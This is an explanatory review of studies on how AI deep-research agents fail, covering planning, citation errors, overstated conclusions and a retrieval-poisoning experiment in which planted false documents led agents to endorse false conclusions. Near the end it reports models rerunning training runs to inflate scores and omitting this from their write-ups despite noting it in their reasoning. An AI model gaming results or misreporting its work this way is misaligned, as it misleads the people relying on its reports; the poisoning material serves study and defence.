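Separate contexts gave the most faithful reasoning and the lowest accuracy of the three methods, though accuracy was still above the 79.7% the model scored when it answered directly after seeing examples. The large difference came from the suggested answer. A call that contains only "When was the band Paramore formed?" doesn't reveal which answer the user favours. The first and last calls still include the suggestion, which may be why accuracy fell at all. When the question was split inside one context, accuracy dropped further than with ordinary reasoning.

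The choice therefore depends on how often requests contain a wrong suggestion. If a share q of them do, ordinary reasoning scores about 86.0 − 21.3q and separate contexts about 81.8 − 9.2q. On these figures, separate contexts score higher only when more than about 35% of requests contain a wrong suggestion. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen found a false assumption in 13% of questions, and at that rate separate contexts would have lowered accuracy.

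Faithfulness also has a drawback that the scores don't measure. When a model relies on its written steps, a reader can learn more by checking them, but a wrong step is more likely to change the answer.

Some sub-questions made no sense outside the original context. The model would write the equivalent of "Can they all charge overnight?", but the new context didn't include what "they" referred to, how many there were or where they were. Sometimes the planning call then repeated the sub-question instead of rewording it. Newer systems try to prevent this. Turali and colleagues' program, for example, looks for sub-questions that depend on an earlier answer but aren't marked that way in the plan.

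More recent experiments support the idea that a model's search is affected by what else is in its context. Xiao and Yu filled a model's context with either ten search steps along a dead end or ten neutral steps of the same length. Qwen3-Next moved on to a productive line of search in 87% of runs after the neutral steps and 23.5% after the dead end. The rate fell by 4 to 17 percentage points for seven other models and didn't fall for one. Describing the earlier work as another assistant's made no detectable difference, so a new model that inherits the full notes may get stuck in the same way.

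Many builders now choose something between full sharing and full isolation. In *DAGent* (Liu, Sun and Tan, 2026), each step receives short summaries of the steps it depends on, including their stated confidence and open doubts. If a summary is too thin, the step can request details from the full record, which happened in 11 to 22% of tasks depending on the benchmark. With the model Qwen3-32B, the system answered an average of 55.9% of questions correctly across three benchmarks. Accuracy fell to 45.5% without the rule that limits which summaries a step sees, and to 52.9% without access to the full records. Summaries can still lose details that matter, a problem a later section examines.

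### What an explicit plan adds

Requiring an agent to write a plan has brought modest gains by itself. In *DEEPPLANNER*, Fan, Yao and colleagues (2025) adapted DeepResearcher, a trained search agent with no separate planning step, so that it had to write a plan before its first search and could revise it later. The average score on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 63.4 to 64.4. It reached 67.1 when they also changed the training to put more weight on uncertain parts of the plan and on efficient solutions to harder questions.

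The one-point gain may understate the effect of planning, because the planning version trained on 3,072 questions with 8 attempts at each, while DeepResearcher trained on 8,000 with 16 attempts at each. The average score rose by about 4 points on the three benchmarks whose questions need a single lookup, but fell by about 1 point on the four that need several linked steps, mainly because of one benchmark. These results don't fit the idea that plans help most with complicated questions.

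Fan and colleagues also describe a question about the birthplace of someone's father. The planning agent first identified the father and then searched for his birthplace. A version trained without the planning stage mixed up the two goals, picked the wrong man because of a similar name and gave a wrong answer.

*Plan Before Search* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports clearer gains on linked questions. Its agents write all the sub-questions before searching, so that a partly relevant page cannot misdirect the next search. Compared with agents that summarise what they find but don't plan, they gave exactly correct answers to more multi-step questions in all 12 model versions tested, with an average gain of 5.3 percentage points. The models were small, and the planning agents also received extra training on examples of good runs, which may explain some of the gain.

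A plan written at the start can also hurt results if the agent can't change it. Liu and colleagues compared three kinds of planning in their system. A complete, fixed plan gave 43.7% correct answers, and a complete plan that the system could repair later gave 51.2%. A plan that grew a few steps at a time, based on what the search had found, gave the 55.9% reported above. The repairable plan also used 18 to 40% more text, partly on branches that contributed nothing to the answer. An agent has little information when it first divides up a question, and some sub-questions, like the one about a new transformer for the depot, only come up during the research.

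Turali and colleagues tested a larger package, which combined a structured plan, findings attached to each sub-question and the ability to revise the plan. Their system answered 41.3% of 150 search questions (a third each easy, medium and hard) with ordinary notes and 58.0% with the package. Names found earlier also reappeared in later searches much more often (77% against 32%), which suggests that the agents made better use of what they had found. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the plan from that of the better record-keeping.

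### Checking the plan before research begins

Programs can catch structural errors in plans. Turali and colleagues' system looks for circular dependencies, references to sub-questions that don't exist, and plans with no final answer or more than one. A model proposes repairs, and the program checks them before applying them. *FARS* (2026), a system that runs whole research studies, sends a plan back for rewriting if it fails validation. A plan that omits the grid connection would pass any purely structural test, because the omission isn't a structural error.

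A model or a person has to judge coverage. The verifier in *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026) assesses whether the outline is complete, but it also reads the planner's reasoning, which could lead it to accept the planner's omissions. The critic in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) is more independent because it receives five candidate research questions without the author's scores or ranking, though the author can still reject its criticism.

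Users know things that no model can look up, such as whether the city plans to sell the depot. *IDRBench* (2026) lets an agent ask the user about key terms and the outline before research starts, and about scope and priorities once it is under way. *ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) lets the user pause a run and edit the plan. An agent's questions help only if someone is there to answer them. In the automated tests of *LifeSearch*, some runs ended without a report because the agent had asked for clarification and received no reply.

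Three checks target the failures described earlier and need few resources. None of these studies measured each check's effect separately, so the case for the checks rests mainly on how the failures arise.

The agent can restate each restriction in the request on its own line, next to the sub-questions it applies to. For the city, the lines might be "existing depot", "January temperatures", "the next order" and "this year's budget". The list makes it easy to spot a restriction that has no sub-question, and in later steps the agent can check its findings against the list instead of searching a long context for the original wording.

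Several fresh sessions can also write plans from the request alone. The useful sub-questions often appear in only one plan, so the agent should pool the plans and examine the differences. A majority vote would discard the grid connection if only one planner in three had thought of it. Suppose each plan has a 30% chance of missing it. Two independent plans would both miss it 9% of the time, but if their omissions had a correlation of 0.5, both would miss it about 20% of the time (0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21). Plans from different models, or from a model and a bus engineer, are less likely to miss the same questions. *Don't Stop Early* drew its question list from experts, AI reports and annotators, and each source added something.

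The most direct check is to write down, before any research, which answer to each sub-question would change the advice.

| Sub-question | Answer that would overturn "buy electric" |
|---|---|
| How far do the buses run in January? | Less than the city's shortest routes |
| How do running costs compare with diesel? | Higher by more than the city would pay for cleaner air |
| Which manufacturer has sold the most buses? | None |

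The agent can drop the sales question. It should then ask what else could overturn the advice, even if every answer in the table were favourable. Working through a day of operation, from the depot to the routes and back, leads to charging and so to the missing grid connection. The agent should do this before drafting, because a finished draft can draw attention to whatever it already discusses. *DS-STAR* (2025), a data-analysis system, asks for further sub-questions after a first report. These must add new information, but they must also be answerable from the available data, which would exclude a grid question if nobody had supplied the utility's terms.

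Writing down the answers that would change the advice also exposes loaded wording. For example, "How much will the city save?" assumes that the city won't lose money. The safest fix is to reword the sub-question neutrally, because having a model reject assumptions it believes are false causes many false alarms. In one of Wang, Shwartz and Gonen's tests, Gemini 3 Flash with web search correctly rejected 94% of false assumptions but also rejected 24% of true ones. If 13 out of 100 assumptions were false, it would correctly reject about 12 and mistakenly reject about 21. On questions about cancer, the same model rejected 69% of true assumptions.

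Telling an agent to look for evidence against its leading hypothesis also has mixed effects. In Xiao and Yu's exploratory test, where the users' suggestions were wrong, this instruction raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30 points and Qwen3-Next's by 23. With the same instruction, MiniMax M2.5 opened more of the opposing documents, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

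## Finding and using sources

Even if the plan for the bus order now covers everything it should, including the grid connection, the agent still has to find evidence for each sub-question and report it correctly. For example, to report that "in another city's winter trial, the buses lost 30% of their range," the agent has to write a search query, choose which results to open, take the figure from a page and attach a citation. It can make a mistake at any of these steps.

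| What goes wrong | In the bus case | Would comparing the claim with the cited page reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor query | The agent searches for "electric bus range" and never finds the winter trial | No |
| Weak source | It takes the figure from a bus dealer's blog | No |
| Good source ignored | It opens the trial report but uses the range in the manufacturer's brochure | No |
| Invented claim | No page it opened contains the 30% figure | Yes |
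| Wrong page cited | The trial report contains the figure, but the citation leads to a price list | Yes |

Every citation in the report can still be correct after any of the first three mistakes. These mistakes are also easy to undercount, which is one reason retrieval looked so low-risk in the TELBench records.

### Auditing a research record

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, tried to measure most of these failures with a benchmark, DeepHalluBench. They gave 100 queries to six research agents: the commercial products Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen and Grok, and an open-source system from Salesforce. They reconstructed the commercial agents' research records from what their web pages displayed, then split each record into individual claims and actions, such as one planned search. Grok's page doesn't display its plans, so they could not score its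 actions.

An automatic checker tests each claim as follows:

1. It collects the text that should support the claim. For a claim in the final report, this is the cited pages. For a claim in the agent's notes, it is everything the agent retrieved.
2. It picks the five most relevant passages, each 15 sentences long. A small model accepts the claim if it is more than 99% confident that a passage supports it. A larger language model decides the remaining cases.
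3. If the cited pages don't support a claim, the checker looks through everything else the agent retrieved. If it finds support there, the claim is misattributed. If not, the claim is invented.
4. An unsupported claim in the notes gets a second chance. The checker accepts it if it is common knowledge or follows reasonably from earlier claims that had support.

"Invented" here means that no retrieved page supports the claim. The claim may still be true, because the model may have remembered it from training.

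A language model checks each action against the user's query, the earlier actions and related findings. It determines whether the action departs from the request and whether it builds on a claim invented earlier. The checker also splits the query into restrictions and counts those that no action addressed.

The last measure concerns good sources that the agent retrieved and ignored. The checker groups similar passages into clusters and ranks the clusters by relevance to the query. It treats a cluster as used if at least one of its passages supports a claim. Each ignored cluster adds a penalty:

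penalty = size of cluster × number of lower-ranked clusters the agent used ÷ rank of cluster

The score, from 0 to 1, is the sum of the penalties divided by an estimate of the worst possible sum. An agent scores badly if it skips large, relevant clusters and uses less relevant ones.

| Agent | Invented claims | Misattributed claims | Underuse of good evidence (0 to 1) | Actions that depart from the request | Restrictions neglected | Actions built on earlier invented claims |
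|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 3.1% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | – | – | – |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 2.2% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

The agents invented about 10 to 15% of their claims and misattributed 7 to 21%. OpenAI's agent misattributed the fewest claims and neglected the fewest restrictions, but it invented more claims than any other agent except Grok. Salesforce's system made the best use of relevant evidence, possibly because it retrieved less, but it misattributed the most claims and neglected more than a quarter of the restrictions.

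Half of the queries called for short answers. Zhan and colleagues made 25 of these impossible by altering a detail, such as a date, so that no answer met the conditions. Each agent had two attempts at every short-answer query. Gemini never recognised an impossible one. Salesforce's system recognised 80% of them and Qwen 72%, but neither answered any of the 25 answerable queries correctly. OpenAI's agent did best on those, answering 28% correctly. A system that rarely commits to an answer will do well on impossible queries, so high scores on them are weak evidence that it can tell the two kinds apart.

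### How far to trust these rates

Zhan and colleagues deliberately chose hard queries. They ran 322 candidates from three existing benchmarks through two other open-source research agents, kept the 25 from each benchmark that produced the worst error scores, and added the 25 impossible ones. The rates therefore probably overstate how often an agent invents claims in ordinary use. The selection affects comparisons between the six agents less, because all six faced the same queries and none was used to select them.

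The checker also makes mistakes. It gave the right verdict on 95.2% of claims in a test set based on Wikipedia, but on only 87.3% of scientific claims. That error rate of nearly 13% is about as high as the measured rate of invented claims, so the checker may have wrongly flagged some of them. But it is also instructed to accept doubtful claims, which would make it miss some invented ones. Two human annotators reviewed 20 research records and corrected the checker's instructions over three rounds. In the last round they found only minor discrepancies, in about 4% of the items. That figure is probably too low, because they used the same 20 records in every round.

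### Evidence that comes early or often

Zhan and colleagues found that the agents used many more passages from early searches than from late ones. The agents tended to underuse good evidence more as the run went on, even when the search results were getting better. Zhan and colleagues call this an anchor effect, and suggest that agents stop paying attention to new information once their context is full of early findings. In the bus case, the agent might open the brochure first and the winter trial last, and base its section on range mainly on the brochure.

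Early searches are broad and supply most of the facts a report needs, while later ones often confirm a detail or fill a gap, so even a careful agent would take less from them. That could explain part of this pattern, but not why agents would skip late evidence that was more relevant than what they used. A better model may not solve the problem. When Zhan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's system and tested it on 20 queries, early searches still supplied about 39% of the evidence it used.

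The agents also seemed to prefer information that appeared in many places. Among the most relevant quarter of clusters, they ignored 83.6% of the small ones and 74.4% of the large ones, although the two groups were almost equally relevant. All six systems ignored a larger share of the small clusters. This preference could hurt the city, because twenty websites may repeat the manufacturer's range figure while only one page reports the winter trial.

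The counting rule probably produces some of this gap by itself, because one used passage makes the whole cluster count as used, and larger clusters have more chances to contain one. If an agent ignores each passage 83.6% of the time, independently, it will ignore both passages in a cluster of two only 70% of the time (0.836²), which is even lower than the 74.4% for large clusters. The choices aren't really independent, since passages in the same cluster resemble one another. Even so, the comparison doesn't establish that agents treat repetition as a sign of importance. Repetition can also be a good reason to trust a claim, if the pages didn't copy from one another.

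### Early errors and their consequences

Two of DeepHalluBench's results seem hard to reconcile. In the five systems with visible plans, only 0.2 to 1.8% of actions relied on an earlier invented claim. But in Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to other errors occurred in the first third of the run.

These percentages have different denominators. The first is a share of all actions, most of which are fine, while the second is a share of only the errors that led to others. The second also includes invented claims that led to further invented claims, whereas the first counts only actions.

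Even a small share of misdirected actions can matter when a run is long. The 20 records that the annotators reviewed had about 155 actions each. At that length, Gemini's rate of 1.1% comes to nearly two misdirected actions per run, and Perplexity's 0.2% comes to about one in every three runs. Just one could seriously affect the result. For example, if the agent wrongly notes that the depot has a spare transformer, it may never look up the price of a new one.

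The 57% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because early errors have more of the run ahead of them in which to cause trouble. Suppose errors occur evenly throughout the run and each has the same small chance of leading to any later error. An error at time t, where t goes from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, then has a chance of causing others proportional to 1 − t. The first third's share is

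∫₀^⅓ (1 − t) dt ÷ ∫₀¹ (1 − t) dt = (5/18) ÷ (1/2) = 5/9, or about 56%.

So a figure just above 57% is close to what we would expect even if early errors were no more harmful per step than late ones. The result doesn't show that agents handle early errors especially badly, though checking early findings is still sensible.

### Support is not truth

DeepHalluBench tests whether the retrieved pages support a claim, not whether the claim is true. Published scores can make the two hard to tell apart.

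In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to write investment reports on 25 randomly chosen large US companies, modelled on reports by professional analysts. A language model extracted about 19 to 27 claims per report and compared each with its cited source. Haque and colleagues call the share of claims that passed the "factuality rate", but it measures whether the cited sources support the claims rather than whether the claims are true. The table gives their results for reports that followed the format of one of two analyst firms.

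| | OpenAI | Gemini | Grok | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited source supports the claim | 86.0% | 69.6% | 53.2% | 75.6% |
| Claim absent from the cited source | 11.2% | 17.3% | 34.1% | 18.5% |
| Impossible to verify | 2.9% | 13.1% | 12.7% | 5.9% |

The last row covers links that were too general, didn't open, or led to pages whose content changes, such as a live share price. A claim in that row may have been correct when the agent wrote it, but the reader can't check it.

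These tasks were not chosen to provoke errors, so the high error rates in DeepHalluBench can't be due to hard queries alone. In all four systems, cited sources supported numerical claims less often than descriptive ones (73.7% versus 88.7% for Perplexity). The agents ran on models from 2025, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models may do better.

The following formula shows how support and truth are related:

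P(true) = P(supported) × P(true if supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true if unsupported)

In OpenAI's reports, 86% of claims are supported by the cited pages. If 95% of those claims and half of the unsupported ones are true, then 89% of all claims are true (0.86 × 0.95 + 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.89). If the sources are worse and only 80% of the supported claims are true, the total falls to 76%. Checking claims against the cited pages would not reveal this difference, because the support rate is 86% in both cases. To test whether claims are true, a checker has to look for evidence beyond the cited pages, as DeepFact's verifier, covered in a later section, is meant to do.

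### One misleading document

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, measured what happens when an agent finds a page that is relevant, well written and wrong. For each of 100 research tasks, they wrote a specific false conclusion and confirmed by hand that it was false. In one example, they made up a new command for a piece of chemistry software and wrote that it solved the user's problem and that 92% of research groups had adopted it.

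A language model then wrote documents supporting each conclusion, styled as papers, news articles, blogs or forum posts, and attributed them to invented institutions of high, medium or low authority. Zhu and colleagues ran five other checks, each using a model with web search, and kept only the documents judged misleading in all five. After manual screening, they added the remaining 5,933 documents to the agents' search results without publishing them on the web.

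Researchers tested two open-source agent frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models. They counted a report as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion in the planted documents, not if it merely mentioned it. No reports failed without planted documents, but an average of 54.7% failed with one. Planting more copies made little difference, with failure rates of 61.0% for three documents and 58.3% for five. The documents' position in the search results also hardly mattered.

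Timing and appearance mattered more. The figures below are averages over the six combinations of framework and model, with up to three planted documents per run.

| Condition | Reports that endorsed the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Documents in the first search results | 40.5% |
| Documents in later searches | 44.2% |
| Documents in the last search results before writing | 85.5% |
| Written as a paper | 61.0% |
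| Written as a blog | 53.0% |
| Written as a news article | 44.0% |
| Written as a forum post | 37.5% |
| Paper from a high-authority institution | 61.0% |
| Paper from a medium-authority institution | 57.7% |
| Paper from a low-authority institution | 46.2% |

The agents trusted the latest documents most, which seems to contradict the anchor effect. But the two experiments measured different things. Zhan and colleagues counted how many passages agents used from ordinary search results, whereas Zhu and colleagues planted documents that answered the user's question directly. Agents may generally neglect late results but still rely on a late page that offers a complete answer, especially when no further search can displace it. Repetition also didn't help much in the second experiment, perhaps because a single document already gave the agent everything it needed.

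Gemini Deep Research, the one commercial product in the study, also adopted false conclusions in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. The rate was much lower, at 8%, when the documents came from low-authority institutions. Zhu and colleagues could not alter its web results, so they supplied the documents as local files. The agent may have given these more weight than web results because they seemed to come from the user.

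These rates measure how easily agents can be misled, not how often it happens. The documents fitted each task closely, and even the short previews in the search results stated or implied the false conclusion. Few topics on the open web have a false page that matches the question so well. Many of the conclusions also involved things that don't exist. Accurate pages rarely mention such things to deny them, so the agent would have had to treat the lack of confirmation as a warning.

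All three models that ran the agents were among the five that had judged every document misleading. The five agreed partly because Zhu and colleagues had discarded or rewritten any document that a model accepted. Still, a model that rejected a document when asked to check it could adopt that document's conclusion while writing a report.

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences in DeerFlow. One was an instruction to treat retrieved information as unverified until reliable independent sources confirmed it. The other was a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim, using the same model and the same contaminated search results.

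| Defence | Range over three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction before research | 37–57% |
| Check of the finished report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

The combination worked best for two of the models, but for the third, Intern-S1-Pro, it gave 62%, worse than either defence alone. The second agent could find the planted documents again and take them as confirmation, so it was prone to the same errors as the first. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking evidence whenever it enters the agent's notes or conclusions, but they did not test checking each document separately as it arrived. As a simple precaution, the city could ask where the winter figure originally came from and whether anyone without a stake in selling buses has measured it.

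### Citations to works that don't exist

Some citations refer to sources that do not exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such citations among 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, which holds journal articles, and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which hold preprints (papers that authors post before journal review).

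Zhao and colleagues searched for each cited title in large databases of academic work, filtered out references to non-academic sources, and looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar. Some references had no match even before language models came into wide use, because of typing errors or obscure publications. The researchers took that earlier rate of unmatched references as a baseline and counted only the excess over it, so they could estimate how many citations are invented without deciding which ones.

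By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers social science and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, these four collections would have gained 146,932 invented citations in 2025. Most of the growth came from papers with a few bad references among many good ones. Rates were higher in fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, which supports the view that language models are the main cause.

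Existing checks stopped few invented citations. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. Among 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the invented citations remained in the published version.

These are papers by human authors, some of whom used AI, so the rates are weak evidence about research agents. An agent that cites only pages it has opened should rarely cite something that doesn't exist. The risk is greater when a model cites from memory. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited 69,557 citations from ten models. Across 3,030 responses, no model gave formal citations unless asked, so the invented ones came from requests to cite. Keeping only citations that at least three models produced raised the share that were accurate from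 16.5% to 95.6%. This filter works well because different models seldom invent the same title.

An October 2025 report by the consulting firm KPMG on companies' use of AI combined several kinds of citation error. KPMG removed the report in June 2026 after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what it said about them, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said* (Constantin, 2026). Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI by Using AI to* quotes an analysis by GPTZero, a company that makes an AI detector. The analysis found that 5 of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources, 28 attached altered titles or false details to a real source, and 12 were too vague or flawed to trace.

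GPTZero attributes the errors to AI, and The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* suggests careless use of AI search, but nobody has established how KPMG wrote the report. It was public for about eight months under a well-known firm's name. A research agent that repeated one of its false case studies and cited the report correctly would have passed any check of whether the source supports the claim.

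## Interpreting the evidence and making a recommendation

An agent can find accurate figures, cite them correctly and still give the city bad advice, because it also has to work out what the figures mean for this city and whether they justify a purchase. In the TELBench records, decision steps had the highest error rate of any kind of work.

### How correct facts lead to a wrong conclusion

Suppose the 30% loss of range comes from a winter trial on flat routes, with buses whose heaters burned diesel. If the agent writes "electric buses lose 30% of their range in winter", it extends the finding to all electric buses, including those on hilly routes. It also leaves out the diesel heaters, and buses with electric heaters would lose more range because those heaters draw on the battery. A checker that looks only for the 30% figure would accept the claim, because the cited page contains it.

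The agent may also mistake a correlation for a cause. If passenger numbers rose in cities that bought electric buses, it may predict a rise here and count the extra fares as a benefit of electric buses. But those cities may also have started running buses more often that year, and new diesel buses on the same schedule might have attracted as many passengers.

When studies conflict, the agent may average their results and overlook the difference in conditions that explains the conflict. This city parks its buses outdoors. Suppose one trial found a 45% range loss for buses kept outdoors overnight, and another found a 15% loss for buses kept indoors. If the agent averages the two, it will expect a 30% loss. A bus that runs 250 km on a mild day would then have a range of 175 km, enough for a short route that needs 160 km a day. With the 45% loss from the outdoor trial, the range is only about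 138 km, so the buses would run out of charge before the end of the day.

### An audit that scored interpretation separately

Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, analyses a dataset and searches the literature for up to 12 hours, then writes reports on its findings. To measure its accuracy, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (*Kosmos*, 2025) had expert scientists mark 102 statements from three reports as supported or refuted. The experts repeated the data analyses and searched the literature for support. For interpretations of results, they judged whether the inference was reasonable. They did not see the code or papers Kosmos cited.

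| Type of statement | Accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis (interpretation) | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Mitchener and colleagues report only the percentages and the total, but no other counts fit them. With 19 synthesis statements, the true accuracy rate could plausibly be from 36% to 77%. Still, if synthesis were as accurate as the other work, a result this low would occur only about 2% of the time. That calculation assumes the statements are independent, but statements from the same report may not be.

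The experts were instructed to assume that the findings behind each interpretation were correct, so the 57.9% excludes errors inherited from the data analysis. Readers of the report can't assume this. If an interpretation rests on one data analysis, and errors in the two are independent, the chance that both are right is about 0.855 × 0.579, or 50%.

One report covered an experiment in which researchers activated the same brain cells in two groups of mice but let only one group cool down. Kosmos attributed a chemical difference between the groups to temperature, and the expert agreed, because both groups had received the same activation. Kosmos also noted that lipids containing polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of membrane lipids in the cooled mice and 30.0% in the warm ones. It called this shift "modest" but still interpreted it as a way the body adapts to cold. The expert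 rejected that conclusion, because the difference might be too small to matter and the control mice fell in between, at 30.6%.

The company that built Kosmos ran this audit, and three reports are a small sample. The evaluators still noted that Kosmos tended to make claims that were too strong. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

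### Conclusions stronger than their sources

A model can draw conclusions that go beyond the evidence even when it summarises only one text. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it made an unquantified statement about a whole category ("parental warmth is protective"), reported a result in the present tense, or turned a result into a recommendation.

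Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries contained one for each of four models tested in March 2025.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

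Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more common overall, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced fewer. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of full medical articles with summaries that experts had written of the same articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this is not the same as being 4.85 times as likely.)

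The study did not assess whether the broader conclusions were justified, and a change from past to present tense may do no harm. All ten models it tested are out of date, so the rates don't describe today's agents.

A newer study, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), tested agents that write whole reports. It defines "smoothing" as drawing a conclusion that has some support but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants. For each main conclusion in a report, one model call searches the cited documents for support and another searches for anything that limits or contradicts it. Further calls group this evidence by topic, and a judge model then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially too strong, and 4 or more means it is severely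 so.

They tested seven systems on four sets of research questions. The table gives the results for the largest set, ResearcherBench, where each report contained six or seven such conclusions on average.

| System | Materially too strong | Severely too strong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 52% | 4% |
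| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

The first column includes the severe cases. No system scored below 22% for materially overstated conclusions on any of the four sets.

The exact shares are uncertain because the scoring requires judgement. Two people scored the same 73 claims and gave identical scores to 58% of them. One of them gave a score of 3 or higher to 62% of the claims that the judge model scored that high. The number of documents cited probably doesn't explain Gemini's result. Its agent cited two to five times as many as the GPT systems, so a search for contrary evidence could find more, but within each system the number of documents had almost no relation to the scores.

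Some conclusions combined findings that nobody had tested together, such as one report's conclusion that three ways of speeding up a model would jointly keep response times low. Others left out the conditions of an experiment, or used phrases such as "definitively proves". The problem was worse when the question asked which of two approaches was more promising, perhaps because such questions encourage the agent to pick one and defend it. The city's question about electric buses is similar.

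Agents also cite many pages that they haven't opened. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search previews, which had a median length of 585 characters and can easily leave out a qualifier. Even a full abstract may be misleading. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate how strongly different parts of journal articles stated the main claim. Except in the social sciences and humanities, abstracts and conclusions tended to state it more strongly than discussions did.

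Models may not discount such claims enough. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that models rated scientific conclusions higher than both laypeople and experts did. The higher ratings may sometimes be justified, because a model can draw on more of the related literature.

Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 write their reports again under different conditions. These are the shares of conclusions that were materially too strong:

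| Condition | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| With instructions to match claims to the evidence | 26% | 44% |
| With the full text of the cited documents | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

The instructions worked best when the input included the qualifications the model was supposed to respect. This may partly explain why Peters and Chin-Yee's request for accuracy backfired with most models, although they also used older models and a vaguer instruction.

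A more careful conclusion can be less useful for a decision. One original report advised using "soft" means to protect what an AI system has learned, instead of permanently freezing parts of the system. The version written with documents and instructions presented both as options. This was truer to the sources, which contained evidence for both, but it no longer recommended one.

### Agents that run whole research projects

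In a longer project, interpretation also determines what the agent tries next. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as if they were conference submissions.

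The agents did the practical work well. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had to find a way to detect when a model receives data unlike the data it was built for. It tried several signals from inside the model and, when those failed, concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap" and a kind of "proof by example".

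A failed test is stronger evidence against an idea when the test has more power, which is the chance that it would detect a real effect. Suppose a useful signal has a 50% chance of existing, and the test never gives a false alarm. If a test with 90% power finds nothing, the chance that the signal exists falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9%. With 40% power, it falls only to 0.30 ÷ 0.80, or about 38%. The agents rejected most of their ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and such tests often have low power.

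Kirgis and colleagues checked the logs and code and found no significant misreporting. One of the AI reviews that the agents obtained included the objection that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not prove the conclusion. The agents mostly responded to such criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, although they needed a better approach. One paper was so heavily hedged that its reviewer found it hard to tell what the agent had done. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

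A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, but the study covers only two questions. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper, which may have encouraged them to present a failed search as a finding.

The research group Epoch AI found worse reporting in a different experiment. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a training method. Epoch compared their results with the gain from a recent human method that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of that gain, but it slowed training, and at similar training times it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

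Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which can inflate a result by chance even if every run is genuine. If scores vary randomly around the same average with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above that average, so a method with no effect can appear to improve the score by 1.5 points. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. In their reasoning, both models identified that the reruns would inflate their scores.

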